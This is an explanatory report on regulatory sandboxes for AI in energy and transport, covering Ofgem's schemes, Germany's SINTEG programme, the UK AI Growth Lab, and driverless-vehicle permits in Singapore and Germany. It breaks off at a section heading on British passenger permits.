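# Regulatory sandboxes for AI in energy and transport: data sharing, liability and the evidence on results

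## What is a regulatory sandbox, and why do AI projects in energy and transport seek one?

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited scheme in which a company tests a new product or service under terms agreed with a regulator. Some schemes exempt the company from particular rules during the test, while others offer only the regulator's advice and close monitoring. Financial regulators developed the idea in the 2010s, and governments have since extended it to health care, data protection, energy, transport and artificial intelligence (AI).

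The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, gave the sandbox its present form. After the Treasury asked whether such a scheme was feasible, the FCA published *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), a plan for a "safe space" where firms could test ideas "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". In one example from the plan, a firm would offer automated financial advice to a limited number of customers, and a human adviser would review each recommendation before any transaction went through. The FCA began taking applications on 9 May 2016, according to a notice on JD Supra, a legal news site. Sandboxes have since spread to data protection, health technology and mobility services, according to *Learning from Practice* (2025), a study by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank.

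The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) counts 263 sandboxes, 90 of them involving AI, in 93 countries. That total is generous, since it includes schemes that never call themselves sandboxes, and the oldest AI entry is a cloud computing platform that the US Food and Drug Administration launched in 2015.

### Sandboxes, testbeds and permits

*Regulatory learning in the EU* (2023), a guidance document by European Commission staff, describes what regulatory sandboxes have in common. They test something genuinely new in a controlled, often real-world setting. The test follows a plan that a competent authority (the public body legally responsible for the scheme) helps to write and then monitors. Safeguards protect safety and consumers, and the regulator aims to learn from the results.

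The Commission's description deliberately leaves out relief from the rules. It requires a sandbox to involve an authority, but not to offer an exemption. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), written for regulators, includes temporary relief in its typical definition. The Commission's version fits current practice better, because European data-protection authorities run sandboxes although they have no power to suspend the law they enforce.

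A technical sandbox, unlike a regulatory one, is a test environment separate from live systems, so tests there cannot harm real customers or services. A grid company might run an algorithm on a year of recorded data to see what the algorithm would have done. The company needs no relief from operating rules, because the algorithm doesn't control the live grid, though privacy law still applies if the records identify households. Of the 90 AI sandboxes in the Datasphere count, 23 are technical, 49 are regulatory and 18 combine the two.

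Testbeds also concentrate on the technology, but they may use real roads or equipment. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, scientific and municipal partners run one where companies test automated driving in real-world conditions. A testbed can operate without a regulator, although the Commission's staff acknowledge that the distinction between testbeds and sandboxes is not always clear in practice.

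An ordinary permit authorises its holder to operate on stated conditions. The authority that issues it wants compliance and need not aim to learn anything. Many sandboxes, including the FCA's, include a permit. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* web page, the scheme "is not regulatory exempt", so a firm that wants to carry on a regulated activity must still obtain authorisation, which in the sandbox covers only the test.

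### What a scheme can offer

The mildest form of help is advice on what existing rules require. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* describes how the French data-protection authority, CNIL, worked with the public employment service France Travail in 2024 on a generative AI tool for jobseekers. CNIL recommended standard prompts that steer users towards entering as little personal data as possible, and filters that block sensitive terms. This advice showed France Travail how to comply with the rules without changing them.

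Relief from penalties goes further. The rule stays in force, but the regulator promises to waive or reduce the penalty for a breach. In 2015 the FCA proposed "no enforcement action" letters, which would protect a firm until the test ended or the FCA closed it. Utah's AI programme can cap fines and give companies time to fix a problem before penalising them. The EU AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, also shields sandbox participants from administrative fines on certain conditions.

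A temporary exemption, or derogation, suspends a specific rule for a fixed time. Portugal, for example, can exempt participants in shared solar pilots from the ordinary rules for dividing electricity among neighbours, so that they can test shares that vary over time. The authority needs a legal basis for granting an exemption, usually an experimentation clause in the legislation. France had to change its energy regulator's mandate first, while the Italian regulator's powers were already broad enough. Austria allowed exemptions from network charges for research projects but had granted none by 2023.

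An exemption also covers only the law of the jurisdiction that grants it. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a company with a Utah waiver can still be held liable under California and federal law.

### What AI does in the two sectors

Electricity generation and consumption on a grid must match from moment to moment. Forecasting models predict demand from weather, the calendar and past consumption, and also predict the output of wind and solar farms. Better forecasts let the operator keep less generating capacity on standby. Balancing software uses these forecasts to schedule when batteries charge or discharge and when car chargers or factories pause.

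AI also helps connect new projects to the grid. Before a solar farm or data centre can join, engineers must study whether the existing lines can carry the extra power, and these studies can have long queues. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, and the utility Duke Energy have successfully streamlined parts of the process with AI, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, reported that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for the same purpose.

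AI can adjust traffic signals to the queues that cameras and sensors detect, instead of leaving them on a fixed timetable. Automated driving systems use AI to identify what is around the vehicle, predict how other road users will move, and steer and brake accordingly. The EU-funded SHOW project involved 74 automated vehicles in urban transport, some in mixed traffic and some in dedicated lanes.

How much a project needs a sandbox depends largely on how much control the software has. A forecast that a control-room engineer may ignore raises few legal questions beyond those about the data it uses. When the same model sends instructions directly to thousands of household batteries, it can be subject to rules on who may offer balancing services, who may control a customer's equipment and who is liable for a fault.

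### The rules in the way

Companies that supply or transport energy usually hold a licence, with conditions on matters such as reliability and the treatment of customers. Below the licence, industry codes set the detailed technical and commercial rules on connection, metering and balancing. The Commission's staff attribute many obstacles to the age of this framework, which was designed for large power stations, predictable demand and electricity flowing one way. Balancing rules written for power stations may have no category for ten thousand car chargers controlled by one algorithm. A battery project called TILOS could not establish whether the law would treat storage as generation, transmission or distribution.

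Price regulation is a less obvious obstacle. Many European regulators cap the running costs a network company may recover, but let it recover investment in equipment at cost plus a return. This favours laying a new cable over using software to get more out of the old one, and much AI is software of that kind.

Transport poses a similar problem because many of its rules assume a human driver. Before selling a vehicle model, a manufacturer generally has to show that the design meets technical standards, many of which were written for a person behind a steering wheel. In traffic law, the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment that took effect in 2022 lets an automated driving system meet this requirement if it complies with technical regulations and national law. Each country must therefore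 still decide who takes over the human driver's duties, such as stopping after a collision or obeying a police officer's hand signals. Using AI to control traffic signals raises fewer difficulties because a city can retime its own lights, but the software must still respect safety minimums such as the time a pedestrian needs to cross.

Companies tend to describe all of these limits as barriers to innovation. The Commission's staff dispute that description, because some of the limits protect consumers, competition or the environment. If the authority considers a rule necessary and has ruled out changing it, there is nothing to learn from an experiment, so the rule is not suitable for a sandbox.

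### Why utilities hesitate to go first

The law only partly explains slow adoption. According to *Why can't utilities innovate?* (Roberts, 2026), every utility would rather be third to adopt a new grid technology than first. American utilities spend about 0.2% of their revenue on research and development, although their regulators' association recommended 1% in 1992.

The incentives make this caution fairly rational. If a trial causes a blackout, the company that ran it answers to its regulator and its customers. If the trial works, price regulation tends to pass much of the saving on to customers over time, and other utilities can copy the method without having made the mistakes themselves. CIPL found that companies also fear that joining a sandbox could expose them to enforcement, leak commercial secrets and attract bad publicity.

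A sandbox addresses a project's legal risk but leaves its financial risk unchanged unless the regulator adds money. Italy's regulator did so by raising the rate of return on capital by 2% for smart-grid pilots, but most of the European energy schemes that the Commission reviewed came without funding.

### From application to exit

A company may propose a sandbox for an idea that a rule blocks, or a regulator may pick a rule it wants to test and invite applications. All fourteen European energy schemes in the Commission's review require the project to be innovative, and six also require the applicant to identify the rule that stands in the way. France at first accepted applications only in set periods, then opened the scheme all year. It gets more mature proposals now that applicants don't have to rush for a deadline.

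The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* gives the clearest published timetable. Staff check an application in two to three weeks, and a panel of senior officials aims to decide in a further eight to twelve weeks. An accepted firm then has about four weeks to prepare with a case officer. A firm that needs restricted authorisation must apply for it separately.

Preparing a sandbox involves two documents, which the OECD treats separately. The sandbox plan, which the OECD calls a testing plan, sets out what the trial will test, for how long and with what data, what would count as success, and how to wind the trial down if it goes wrong. A legal document then turns the plan into obligations. It specifies who must report what, what incident would stop the test, and how either party can leave early.

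During the test, the participant reports to the authority, which supervises higher-risk tests more closely. FCA tests typically last around six months. Energy trials take longer, partly because they involve physical equipment, and European schemes grant exemptions of one to ten years. The authority can usually suspend a trial that is harming consumers.

At the end somebody writes up what happened. The FCA asks the firm for a final report within three months, whereas under the EU AI Act the authority writes the exit report. The OECD then sees three possible outcomes for the product:

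- The regulator prohibits it, because its wider effects are harmful.
- The product goes to market under the existing rules.
- The regulator approves it subject to changes, either to the product or to the rules.

The last outcome is difficult for a project that depended on an exemption. When the exemption expires, the old rule applies again, and the service has to stop unless someone has changed the rule. The OECD notes that sandboxes seldom lead straight to new regulation and more often produce revised guidance. It advises regulators not to open a sandbox until they know that each exit is legally possible.

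### What "settled in advance" can mean

Companies often hope a sandbox will settle questions of data and liability before the trial begins. How firmly it can settle them depends on the source of each of the sandbox's terms.

| Source of the term | Who writes it | Whom it binds | How it can change during a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Everyone within its scope | By new legislation, or by an exemption that the statute itself allows |
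| Permit | The competent authority | The holder | The authority amends or withdraws it |
| Contract | The parties | Those who sign | The parties agree to a change |

Real arrangements mix these. In Great Britain, several industry codes are contracts that energy companies must join under their licence conditions. A company that wants to depart from such a code cannot simply agree this with a single partner, but needs an exemption under the code's own procedures or a change to the code. Ofgem, the energy regulator, runs its sandbox schemes within that structure.

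A regulator's promise likewise binds only the regulator. The FCA said in 2015 that its no-enforcement letters would not limit a firm's liability to customers. It considered several safeguards for those customers, which the law firm RPC summarised in *Built on sand?* (2015). One was informed consent, as in a clinical trial. Another was to make the firm agree beforehand to compensate losses and prove that it had the capital to do so.

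Consent works fairly well in finance, where the firm has a list of its test customers, but nobody has a list of the people a test vehicle will meet on a street. Suppose that a city, a bus operator and a software company sign a contract for a driverless shuttle, under which the software company pays for any accident that its code causes. If the shuttle injures a pedestrian, the contract doesn't limit her rights, because she didn't sign it. She can claim against whichever of them local law makes responsible. If that is the operator, it must pay her and then use the contract to recover the money from the software company. If the software company has gone bankrupt by then, the operator bears the loss.

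Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot use a consumer contract to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, so a passenger who accepts the shuttle's terms of carriage also keeps that claim.

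## How can AI be tested in the energy system?

Great Britain is a useful main case because its energy regulator, Ofgem, has set up or proposed four schemes that an AI project might use. The schemes differ in how close the software gets to real customers and in whether Ofgem will relax a rule for the test. The table draws on the comparison in Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026), the 3 June decision that approved the newest scheme.

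| Scheme | What happens | Real customers or networks? | Relief from rules? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Reg Lab | Experts discuss an AI use, real or hypothetical, with the company behind it | No | No | Running since 2025 |
| AI technical sandbox | A company runs its AI on representative data, separately from live systems | No | No | Approved as a pilot, with tests due from early 2027 |
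| Energy Regulation Sandbox | A company tries a new service in the market | Yes | Yes, for a limited time | Running |
| Future Regulation Sandbox | Ofgem tries out a possible rule change before adopting it | Depends on the rule | Yes, through the trial rule | Proposed |

Suppose an electricity supplier wants an algorithm to charge and discharge the batteries in its customers' homes. It could take the design to the AI Reg Lab to find out which obligations apply, then test the algorithm on simulated homes in the technical sandbox. If a live trial would break a rule, such as a metering requirement in an industry code, the supplier would need the Energy Regulation Sandbox. Otherwise, it could start the trial under its ordinary licence. If the tests showed that a rule made no sense for home batteries in general, Ofgem might pass the evidence to the Future Regulation Sandbox.

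A place in the technical sandbox doesn't entitle a company to enter any other scheme, and Ofgem will direct projects to the Energy Regulation Sandbox only if they need an exemption for a live test.

### The AI Reg Lab

Ofgem calls its AI Regulation Lab a table-top exercise, and nobody runs any software during it. An energy company and its technology partner describe a use of AI, and a panel of independent experts questions them about its risks and how it fits Ofgem's AI guidance and the wider energy rules. Panel members attend for one full day in central London for each lab, according to Ofgem's recruitment notice, *AI Regulation Lab Expert Panel Member*. Companies can submit ideas at any time.

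The October 2025 lab considered two hypothetical uses of AI, described in Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab October 2025* (2025). One was a customer-service chatbot that would analyse the tone of messages to spot vulnerable customers and pass them to a human. The other was machine learning for planning infrastructure. The two labs in 2026 dealt with matters closer to running the network.

Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), published in April, presents the findings on a pilot that one energy company and its partner brought to Ofgem in February. The pilot used generative AI to repair old equipment records. The system would sort the records into categories, arrange them in a hierarchy of assets and fill the gaps, partly with synthetic data. The company hoped eventually to use the repaired records to predict which equipment needed maintenance and to build a digital twin, a computer model that mirrors a physical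 system.

Filling the gaps was the contentious part. If the software infers that a component missing from the records is ten years old when it is really forty, an engineer may trust the entry and postpone an inspection. The participants therefore wanted the system to visibly separate authoritative records from the AI's guesses, state a level of confidence, and log every change. They also worried about the security of the language models, especially public off-the-shelf ones. An attacker might feed such a model misleading inputs, and a cloud service shared with other customers might leak confidential data. Another concern was that experienced staff often know things about the equipment that no record contains, and the company would need that knowledge to tell whether the AI's guesses were right.

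Ofgem held the next lab on 8 July 2026, on using AI to support investment decisions in critical national infrastructure. In August it published the lab's six lessons in a second report titled *AI Reg Lab* (2026). Participants agreed that AI may analyse options but that people must remain accountable for the decision. They would not rely on a recommendation for a major investment if nobody could explain or challenge it. They wanted stricter checks for larger investments, data standards and clear data ownership before deployment, and AI fitted into companies' existing engineering and risk reviews. The sixth lesson was that staff need the skill and confidence to question the AI's output.

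These conclusions are sensible, but most would also apply to software that doesn't use AI. The findings are anonymous, contain no measurements, and record participants' views, which Ofgem expressly does not adopt as its own policy. A network company can learn from them which questions to expect, but not whether a particular system would meet a particular licence condition. The French data-protection authority's advice to France Travail was more concrete.

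The July lesson about people making the decisions also applies only in some cases. A board has months to consider an investment, whereas software that balances a grid may send thousands of instructions in a minute, too many for a person to review each one. The audit trails and "kill-switch" that participants suggested at the October 2025 lab are more relevant to automated control. However, a discussion cannot settle the technical question of whether the system remains stable when somebody uses the kill-switch.

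### The AI technical sandbox

Ofgem created the technical sandbox to answer such questions. It first asked for views in July 2025 and received 35 responses. In January 2026 it published a detailed proposal, *AI Technical Sandbox* (2026), which received another 32. On 3 June, Ofgem decided to keep the proposal largely intact and leave many of the details to participation guidance.

Ofgem will run the scheme as a 12-month pilot. During that year, the sandbox will open only for one or more testing rounds, each with a small group of projects, and Ofgem will adjust the scheme between rounds. In each round, Ofgem selects the projects and prepares them for testing, and the projects then run in the controlled environment. Ofgem evaluates them against success criteria agreed in advance and shares the general lessons. Participation is free. Ofgem also plans to give projects access to a suitable computing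 environment where they need one, so that they can avoid a large upfront investment.

A test can cover how accurate a model's output is, how well people can explain it, what data the model uses and how the model fits into a company's working processes. Respondents had pressed for the last of these. A model that forecasts well may still fail in a control room if its warnings arrive too late or if engineers cannot tell which ones matter. Each project also goes through an ethics and safety review before and after the test, with a deeper review for riskier projects.

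Making the environment realistic will probably be the hardest part. For example, software might propose to pause car charging at six in the evening to relieve an overloaded cable. A recording of last year's electricity flows shows what the cable carried without a pause, but not whether thousands of cars would start charging again at seven and overload it a second time. Testing that requires a simulated network that reacts to the software's decisions. The IET, Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, likewise argued to Ofgem that a technical sandbox for AI needs appropriate digital twins, though it considered the rules that Ofgem could relax in a regulatory sandbox relatively straightforward. Ofgem has promised a flexible approach to infrastructure but has not yet specified such a model. It expects applicants to have suitable data and simulation tools or a clear plan for obtaining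 them.

#### How Ofgem will choose projects

The decision keeps the six selection criteria from January:

- A project must not give its participants an unfair commercial advantage.
- It must try something new that is not currently possible in the live market.
- It must be challenging enough to bring clear value to the participants and the sector, for example through better service or a more resilient network.
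- Its position under the rules must be unclear, so that the test can show whether those rules are suitable.
- It must be practical to test, with measures of success and access to representative data.
- It must run under the oversight of a steering group.

The fourth criterion favours software that acts over software that advises, so even a useful demand forecast would struggle to qualify. The first and third criteria tend to conflict, because a project with clear value to its participants is likely to give them an advantage over competitors. Ofgem tries to reduce this advantage by publishing what lessons it can while protecting confidential information. That should narrow the gap, although participants will still know more than companies that have only read the published lessons.

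Ofgem will appoint and chair the steering group, which will include licensees, other market participants, consumer groups and independent experts. Members must have no conflict of interest with the projects they consider. The group will review applications, monitor progress and make recommendations. Under the January proposal, it would approve every project, but Ofgem would make the final decision on participation, so the group's role looks mainly advisory.

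#### Who may lead a project

Only licensees, market participants and operators of essential services may lead a project. Operators of essential services are organisations designated under Britain's 2018 regulations on the security of network and information systems. Market participants are other companies active in the energy market, some of which hold no licence. Ofgem can enforce the law directly against licensees and operators of essential services. Its power over an unlicensed market participant comes mainly from the agreement the company signs to enter the sandbox.

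Technology companies and universities may join as partners, but the lead participant is responsible for the project. Several respondents objected that this shuts out start-ups and specialist AI developers, which cannot lead a test of their own product. The objection has some merit, because a start-up must first persuade an established energy company to sponsor it, and many utilities are reluctant to be the first to adopt a technology.

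Ofgem replied that the pilot needs a lead organisation that is regulated, or close to it, for accountability. Its other reasons were consumer protection and access to operational data, which energy companies hold and start-ups generally don't. It promised clearer guidance on how partners can take part, and said it would keep the rule under review in light of the pilot and consider other ways to include a broader range of innovators.

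The argument about accountability is weaker here than for a live trial, because the tests do not affect real customers. Ofgem's Energy Regulation Sandbox accepts applications from start-ups even though its trials can affect real customers. The argument about data is stronger, because little can be learned from testing a model on unrepresentative data. But it would be less convincing if Ofgem supplied good synthetic datasets, which the sandbox will support according to the June decision. Whether start-ups need to lead may therefore depend on how useful those datasets turn out to be.

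#### The timetable

In June Ofgem planned to publish participation guidance in autumn 2026, open applications in late autumn and begin the first tests in early 2027. It said the launch would depend on the guidance and governance arrangements being ready and on its own capacity to deliver. By 5 December 2026 there was no sign of the guidance or of open applications. Starting tests in early 2027 would therefore leave very little time to receive applications, select projects and prepare them. Ofgem intends to publish the lessons from the pilot by the end of 2027.

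### Live trials and trial rules

When a rule gets in the way of testing an idea on real customers, a company can turn to the older Energy Regulation Sandbox, which covers any kind of innovation, with or without AI. Ofgem's guidance for innovators, *Energy Regulation Sandbox*, says the regulator can support a trial with advice specific to the project, with "comfort", which it describes as shared risk, or with a temporary exemption from a particular rule. For a company ready to enter the market, Ofgem can also confirm that an activity is permissible, without endorsing it, and may lift a rule that blocks it.

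The scheme is open to start-ups, established companies and public or charitable bodies. Applicants do not need a licence, but they must be able to identify the issue they need help with. They can apply at any time, whereas an earlier version accepted applications only in fixed periods. Ofgem also brings in the bodies that administer the industry codes, which a small company with a new charging service might otherwise have to approach separately.

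The exemption removes an obstacle for one project, and the rule stays in place for everyone else. Under the proposed Future Regulation Sandbox, Ofgem would instead select a rule change it was considering, try it for a limited period and then decide whether to adopt it. In its 2023 survey, the European Commission draws the same distinction between "top-down" learning, where regulators gather evidence for a measure they have in mind, and "bottom-up" learning, where they learn from whatever innovators bring to them. The top-down approach has an advantage for AI because ten companies testing the same draft rule would show how it works for different software, whereas the results of ten different exemptions are hard to compare. But the regulator has to know which rule to change, and the evidence for that may have to come from the other schemes first.

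Ofgem has consulted on the Future Regulation Sandbox and in June 2026 still described it as proposed. Ofgem would have discretion over any move from the technical sandbox to a trial rule.

### Germany's SINTEG and other European schemes

Germany has already run live trials on a much larger scale. Its SINTEG ("smart energy showcase") programme ran mainly from 2017 to 2020 in five model regions that covered much of the country. More than 300 companies and other organisations took part. The federal economics ministry contributed over €200 million, and private investment brought the total to around €500 million.

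The regions tested ways of running a grid with a high share of wind and solar power. In the enera project in north-western Germany, the power exchange EPEX SPOT ran a marketplace for local flexibility. When too much wind power threatened to overload the lines, network operators could pay nearby plants or consumers to change how much electricity they fed in or used.

German network charges rewarded large consumers for keeping their demand steady. A factory that raised its consumption at a windy moment to help the grid could increase its annual peak and lose a discount. In June 2017 the government adopted a special ordinance, under a power in the Energy Industry Act, that compensated participants instead of exempting them from the charges. They paid the ordinary charges, then claimed back the financial disadvantage the project had caused them, minus any advantage they had gained from it. The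 ordinance expired in June 2022.

Reimbursement leaves the rule the same for everyone, including the participants, so nobody has to rewrite the charging system for a few factories. Each claim also shows how much money the factory lost under the rule by being flexible. However, somebody must calculate what the factory would have paid without the project, and that figure is always an estimate. Reimbursement also works only for financial obstacles, so it cannot help a company that a rule forbids to act.

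It also does not show whether a service can survive without state support. A factory that adjusts its demand while the state covers the cost may stop when the payments stop, unless the charges themselves change. Ofgem's schemes offer much less money, and free entry to the technical sandbox does not compensate a company for staff time or for losses in a later live trial. British live trials are therefore closer to ordinary commercial conditions, but companies have less reason to take part.

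Other countries in the European Commission's survey used exemptions or opened markets to newcomers. From 2017 Italy's regulator used pilot projects to admit groups of small power plants, batteries and consumers to the market for balancing services, previously open only to large power stations. France's 2019 energy and climate law allows exemptions from the conditions for accessing and using the networks. These last up to four years and can be renewed once.

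Between 2015 and 2018, energy cooperatives and owners' associations in the Netherlands could apply to run experiments in which they generated and supplied power and operated the local network themselves. Dutch law normally keeps these roles separate.

None of these schemes was designed to test AI. SINTEG comes closest, because its projects relied on forecasts of wind and solar output and on automated control of plants and demand. But the projects used software to test a more flexible grid, and the ordinance compensated participants in the same way whatever software they used. The Italian pilots tested whether a group of small devices could deliver the power its operator had promised. The operator might use machine learning to schedule the devices, but the regulator was testing the group's performance. The Dutch experiments concerned ownership and tariffs, and the French exemptions concern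 the networks.

In Britain, the AI Reg Lab and the technical sandbox examine AI software but cannot relax rules. Companies can seek exemptions through the Energy Regulation Sandbox, which has no special provision for AI. A company that wants a learning algorithm to control real equipment under an exemption would have to combine these schemes.

### The AI Growth Lab

The UK government has proposed to bring the two together in a single scheme covering the whole economy. *AI Growth Lab* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025), a call for evidence open from 21 October 2025 to 7 January 2026, describes a sandbox for AI products and services that current regulation hinders. The Lab would make targeted changes to the rules and monitor the results. It might suit energy projects that fall under several regulators. For example, a service that controls electric cars to balance the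 grid can raise questions of energy law, data protection and vehicle safety, but Ofgem can relax only the rules within its own powers.

According to RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab*, the proposal ruled out changes to rules on consumer protection, health and safety, fundamental rights, intellectual property and workers' rights. Many energy rules protect households, so how much the Lab could offer an energy supplier would depend on how "consumer protection" is defined. The government was also considering whether to run one central Lab or let regulators run their own, in which case Ofgem might run a fifth scheme.

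The Lab needs new legislation. On 26 March 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the responses would inform a law the government intended to bring forward (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who supports the Lab, agreed that it would require an Act of Parliament, but asked for a single AI bill covering all sectors instead of several separate ones. The government instead announced a Regulating for Growth Bill in the King's Speech of 13 May, which sets out its planned laws. The bill would include powers to relax rules temporarily for AI tests, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK businesses to get sandboxes, growth duty expands under regulatory reform bill*. Out-Law's *King’s Speech* reported that successful trials could lead to the permanent removal of some requirements, and that the government expected to introduce the bill within months.

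Ministers have changed since the department first proposed the Lab. In early December 2026 the Lab still appeared to be a plan, with no sign that it had opened to applicants. Ofgem has said it will follow the Lab's development and that its own technical sandbox is meant to complement the Lab.

The UK may also get a regulatory sandbox for AI agents that defend critical infrastructure, the public sector and industry against cyber-attacks. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the package of AI spending that Chancellor John Healey announced on 24 October. The package includes £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, part of which will pay for scoping the sandbox. Electricity and gas networks are critical infrastructure, so their operators could be among the first users.

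## How can driverless vehicles and other transport AI be tested in public?

Developers can test energy software at length on recorded data, but they eventually have to move automated driving systems from simulators and closed tracks into real traffic, among people who never agreed to take part. Most governments have therefore set the terms of these trials in traffic law. A company applies for a permit that states which vehicles may drive where, for how long and with whom on board.

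A permit scheme counts as a sandbox if it is time-limited and the authority uses the trials to work out what the permanent rules should be. Relief from ordinary rules is not enough, because a permanent licensing law can also replace rules written for human drivers. By this standard, Singapore runs a sandbox, California runs a licensing system, and Germany and Great Britain have permanent laws with some features of a sandbox.

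| | Singapore | Germany | Great Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Rules with an expiry date | Permanent law with separate testing permits | Permanent law with short first permits | Permanent licensing in stages |
| Who grants permission | Land Transport Authority | Federal authority for the vehicle, state authority for the area | National government, with local consent for taxi-like services | Department of Motor Vehicles, plus the Public Utilities Commission for passenger services |
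| What the applicant must show | Safety documents, then results on a test track and on the road | That the vehicle can drive alone and stop safely if it cannot continue | That the service is safe | Test experience at each stage and, for deployment, the conditions the system can handle |
| Where | Area set by the authority | Approved operating area | Area named in the permit | Roads and conditions the state has approved |
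| How long | Period stated in the authorisation | Testing permits are temporary, operating permits are not tied to a trial | About 12 to 18 months for first pilots, five years at most | Testing permits need renewal, deployment has no set trial period |
| How permission widens | The authority changes the conditions | A new area approval | Renewal or a new permit | The next permit, or approval of more roads and conditions |

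### Singapore's expiring rules

Singapore amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017. Ng (2017), in *Opening Speech by Second Minister for Transport Ng Chee Meng*, argued that automated vehicles were especially promising for a country short of land and workers. Under the *Road Traffic (Autonomous Motor Vehicles) Rules 2017* (Singapore Statutes Online), nobody may let a vehicle drive itself on a public road without authorisation from the Land Transport Authority (LTA). The LTA can authorise either a trial of the technology or a "special use", which can be a working service.

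An applicant for a trial explains its aims and method, lists the vehicles and the automated driving system in each, and supplies documents to support its claim that the vehicles are safe for the intended use. The LTA then sets conditions, which can include confining the vehicles to one area, requiring a safety driver on board, or banning passengers or fares. It can also set different conditions for different vehicles in the same trial, so a company can run one vehicle with passengers while it tests a newer one without them.

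In return, Singapore's *Road Traffic Act 1961* allows the rules to exempt a company's trial from vehicle construction standards and from parts of the laws on buses, taxis and ride-hailing. A company that breaches a condition of its exemption loses the exemption for as long as the breach lasts, and prosecutors can charge it under the original rule. The Act also makes it an offence to obstruct a trial without a reasonable excuse, with a fine of up to S$5,000.

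The rules contain little about how well a vehicle must drive. The Land Transport Authority (LTA) determines that through tests, which it describes on its web page *Autonomous Vehicles*. Every vehicle must first pass Milestone 1, a closed-circuit test of basic manoeuvres at a two-hectare centre that imitates Singapore's roads. The next steps depend on how mature the technology is.

A company can apply for the "deployable" track if its vehicle model has a strong record of at least a year in similar services, using several vehicles. The company demonstrates the vehicle at the intended site, and the LTA reviews the company's procedures and ability to manage vehicles remotely. The vehicle then drives its approved route with an operator on board while the LTA assesses the data. The operator may leave the vehicle only after it passes this stage.

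A less mature system goes on the "developmental" track and keeps its on-board operator throughout. To move to the deployable track, the company must pass a harder Milestone 2 test, which includes simulation and on-road driving. It must then build up a good record over a fixed period and present a realistic plan for a service. Singapore takes foreign experience into account, which should save an established developer time, although a record from wide, dry American streets may be a poor guide to how a vehicle behaves in tropical rain.

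Shuttle services in Punggol, a residential district, show how the Land Transport Authority (LTA) widens permission in practice. Two routes run by the ride-hailing company Grab opened to everyone on 1 April 2026. The LTA announced in *Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol Open for Public Rides* (2026) that rides would be free at first, with a flat fare of S$4 from mid-2026. Paid service was later delayed to the fourth quarter. In July, Grab announced that passengers would be able to book rides on demand, starting with trial riders. The service would then open gradually to the public, with commercial fares late in the year, according to CNA's *Grab to pilot on-demand autonomous vehicle service in Punggol* (2026).

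Singapore's fleet is still small. Xinhua's *Singapore's autonomous vehicles travel 189,300 km in first 9 months of 2026* (2026) reported that the LTA had approved 30 vehicles, 24 of them for passenger services, and that they gave 35,600 rides in those nine months. The LTA had also intended to put six automated buses on two ordinary bus routes from mid-2026, but in October it dropped the plan, which it considered too large, and turned to smaller trials, according to AsiaOne's *LTA drops plan to trial driverless buses on 2 SBS Transit routes* (2026).

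#### An end date that keeps moving

Parliament first gave the sandbox five years, to August 2022. The Land Transport Authority's *Amendments to the Road Traffic Act* (2021) announced an extension to August 2027. In September 2026 the government introduced a bill to extend it again, to 31 December 2028. The new extension is meant to keep current services running until "a more holistic legislation" is in place, according to the Ministry of Transport's *First Reading of Land Transport and Related Matters (No. 2) Bill* (2026). Parliament passed the bill unanimously on 7 October, as AsiaOne's *Singapore moves to crack down on illegal ride-hailing, non-compliant mobility devices* (2026) reported. The new date takes effect once the minister brings the Act into force.

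If the sandbox runs to the end of 2028, it will have lasted more than eleven years, which is long for an experiment. Its rules now support a public transport service as well as trials. The expiry date has had some effect, because the ministry has had to justify the delay to Parliament twice. But once people rely on a shuttle service, letting the sandbox lapse would end it, so an extension is the easiest choice each time.

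The same bill creates a second sandbox, for vehicles on footpaths and cycle paths, until 30 September 2031. A company that wants to run a cleaning robot on a public path currently needs an individual exemption. The Parliament of Singapore's *Land Transport and Related Matters (No. 2) Bill* (2026) adds an option that the road rules lack, an "approved testbed". Only the public authority in charge of the land may operate one, and it can let other organisations run vehicles there. A park authority might then admit several robot makers to one park, all under the authority's approval.

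### Germany's permanent law

Germany went straight to permanent legislation. Its Act on Autonomous Driving, in force since July 2021, added rules on driverless vehicles to the Road Traffic Act, and a 2022 ordinance sets the technical requirements and procedures. The law allows a vehicle to drive without a driver only inside a defined operating area, such as a shuttle route or a district.

A company needs several approvals. The Federal Motor Transport Authority first grants an operating permit, for which the manufacturer must show that the vehicle can follow traffic rules without human help and stop safely when it cannot continue. An authority in the state concerned then decides whether the proposed area suits the vehicle. Finally, the vehicle must be registered like any other. A shuttle company expanding from Hamburg to Munich can keep its vehicle permit but needs a new area approval in Bavaria.

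The law also requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the automated driving system and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. The supervisor doesn't have to watch each vehicle continuously. But a vehicle that must wait for approval in every unusual situation will hold up traffic whenever the supervisor is busy or the connection fails.

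For systems still under development, the Federal Motor Transport Authority can issue a temporary testing permit. The company may use the vehicle only for testing, and someone on site must monitor it constantly. A company that charges passengers must also comply with the Passenger Transport Act. The Act's experimentation clause lets authorities allow departures from its rules for up to five years while a company tries a new kind of service.

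This clause is therefore a sandbox within the German law, but the law does not depend on it. Legislators also told the transport ministry to evaluate the driverless rules after the end of 2023. Companies can invest without fearing that the whole scheme will expire, which is an advantage over Singapore. The drawback is that legislators had to decide in 2021 what a safe driverless vehicle must be able to do, before any company had run a large driverless service in Germany.

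### Britain's passenger permits

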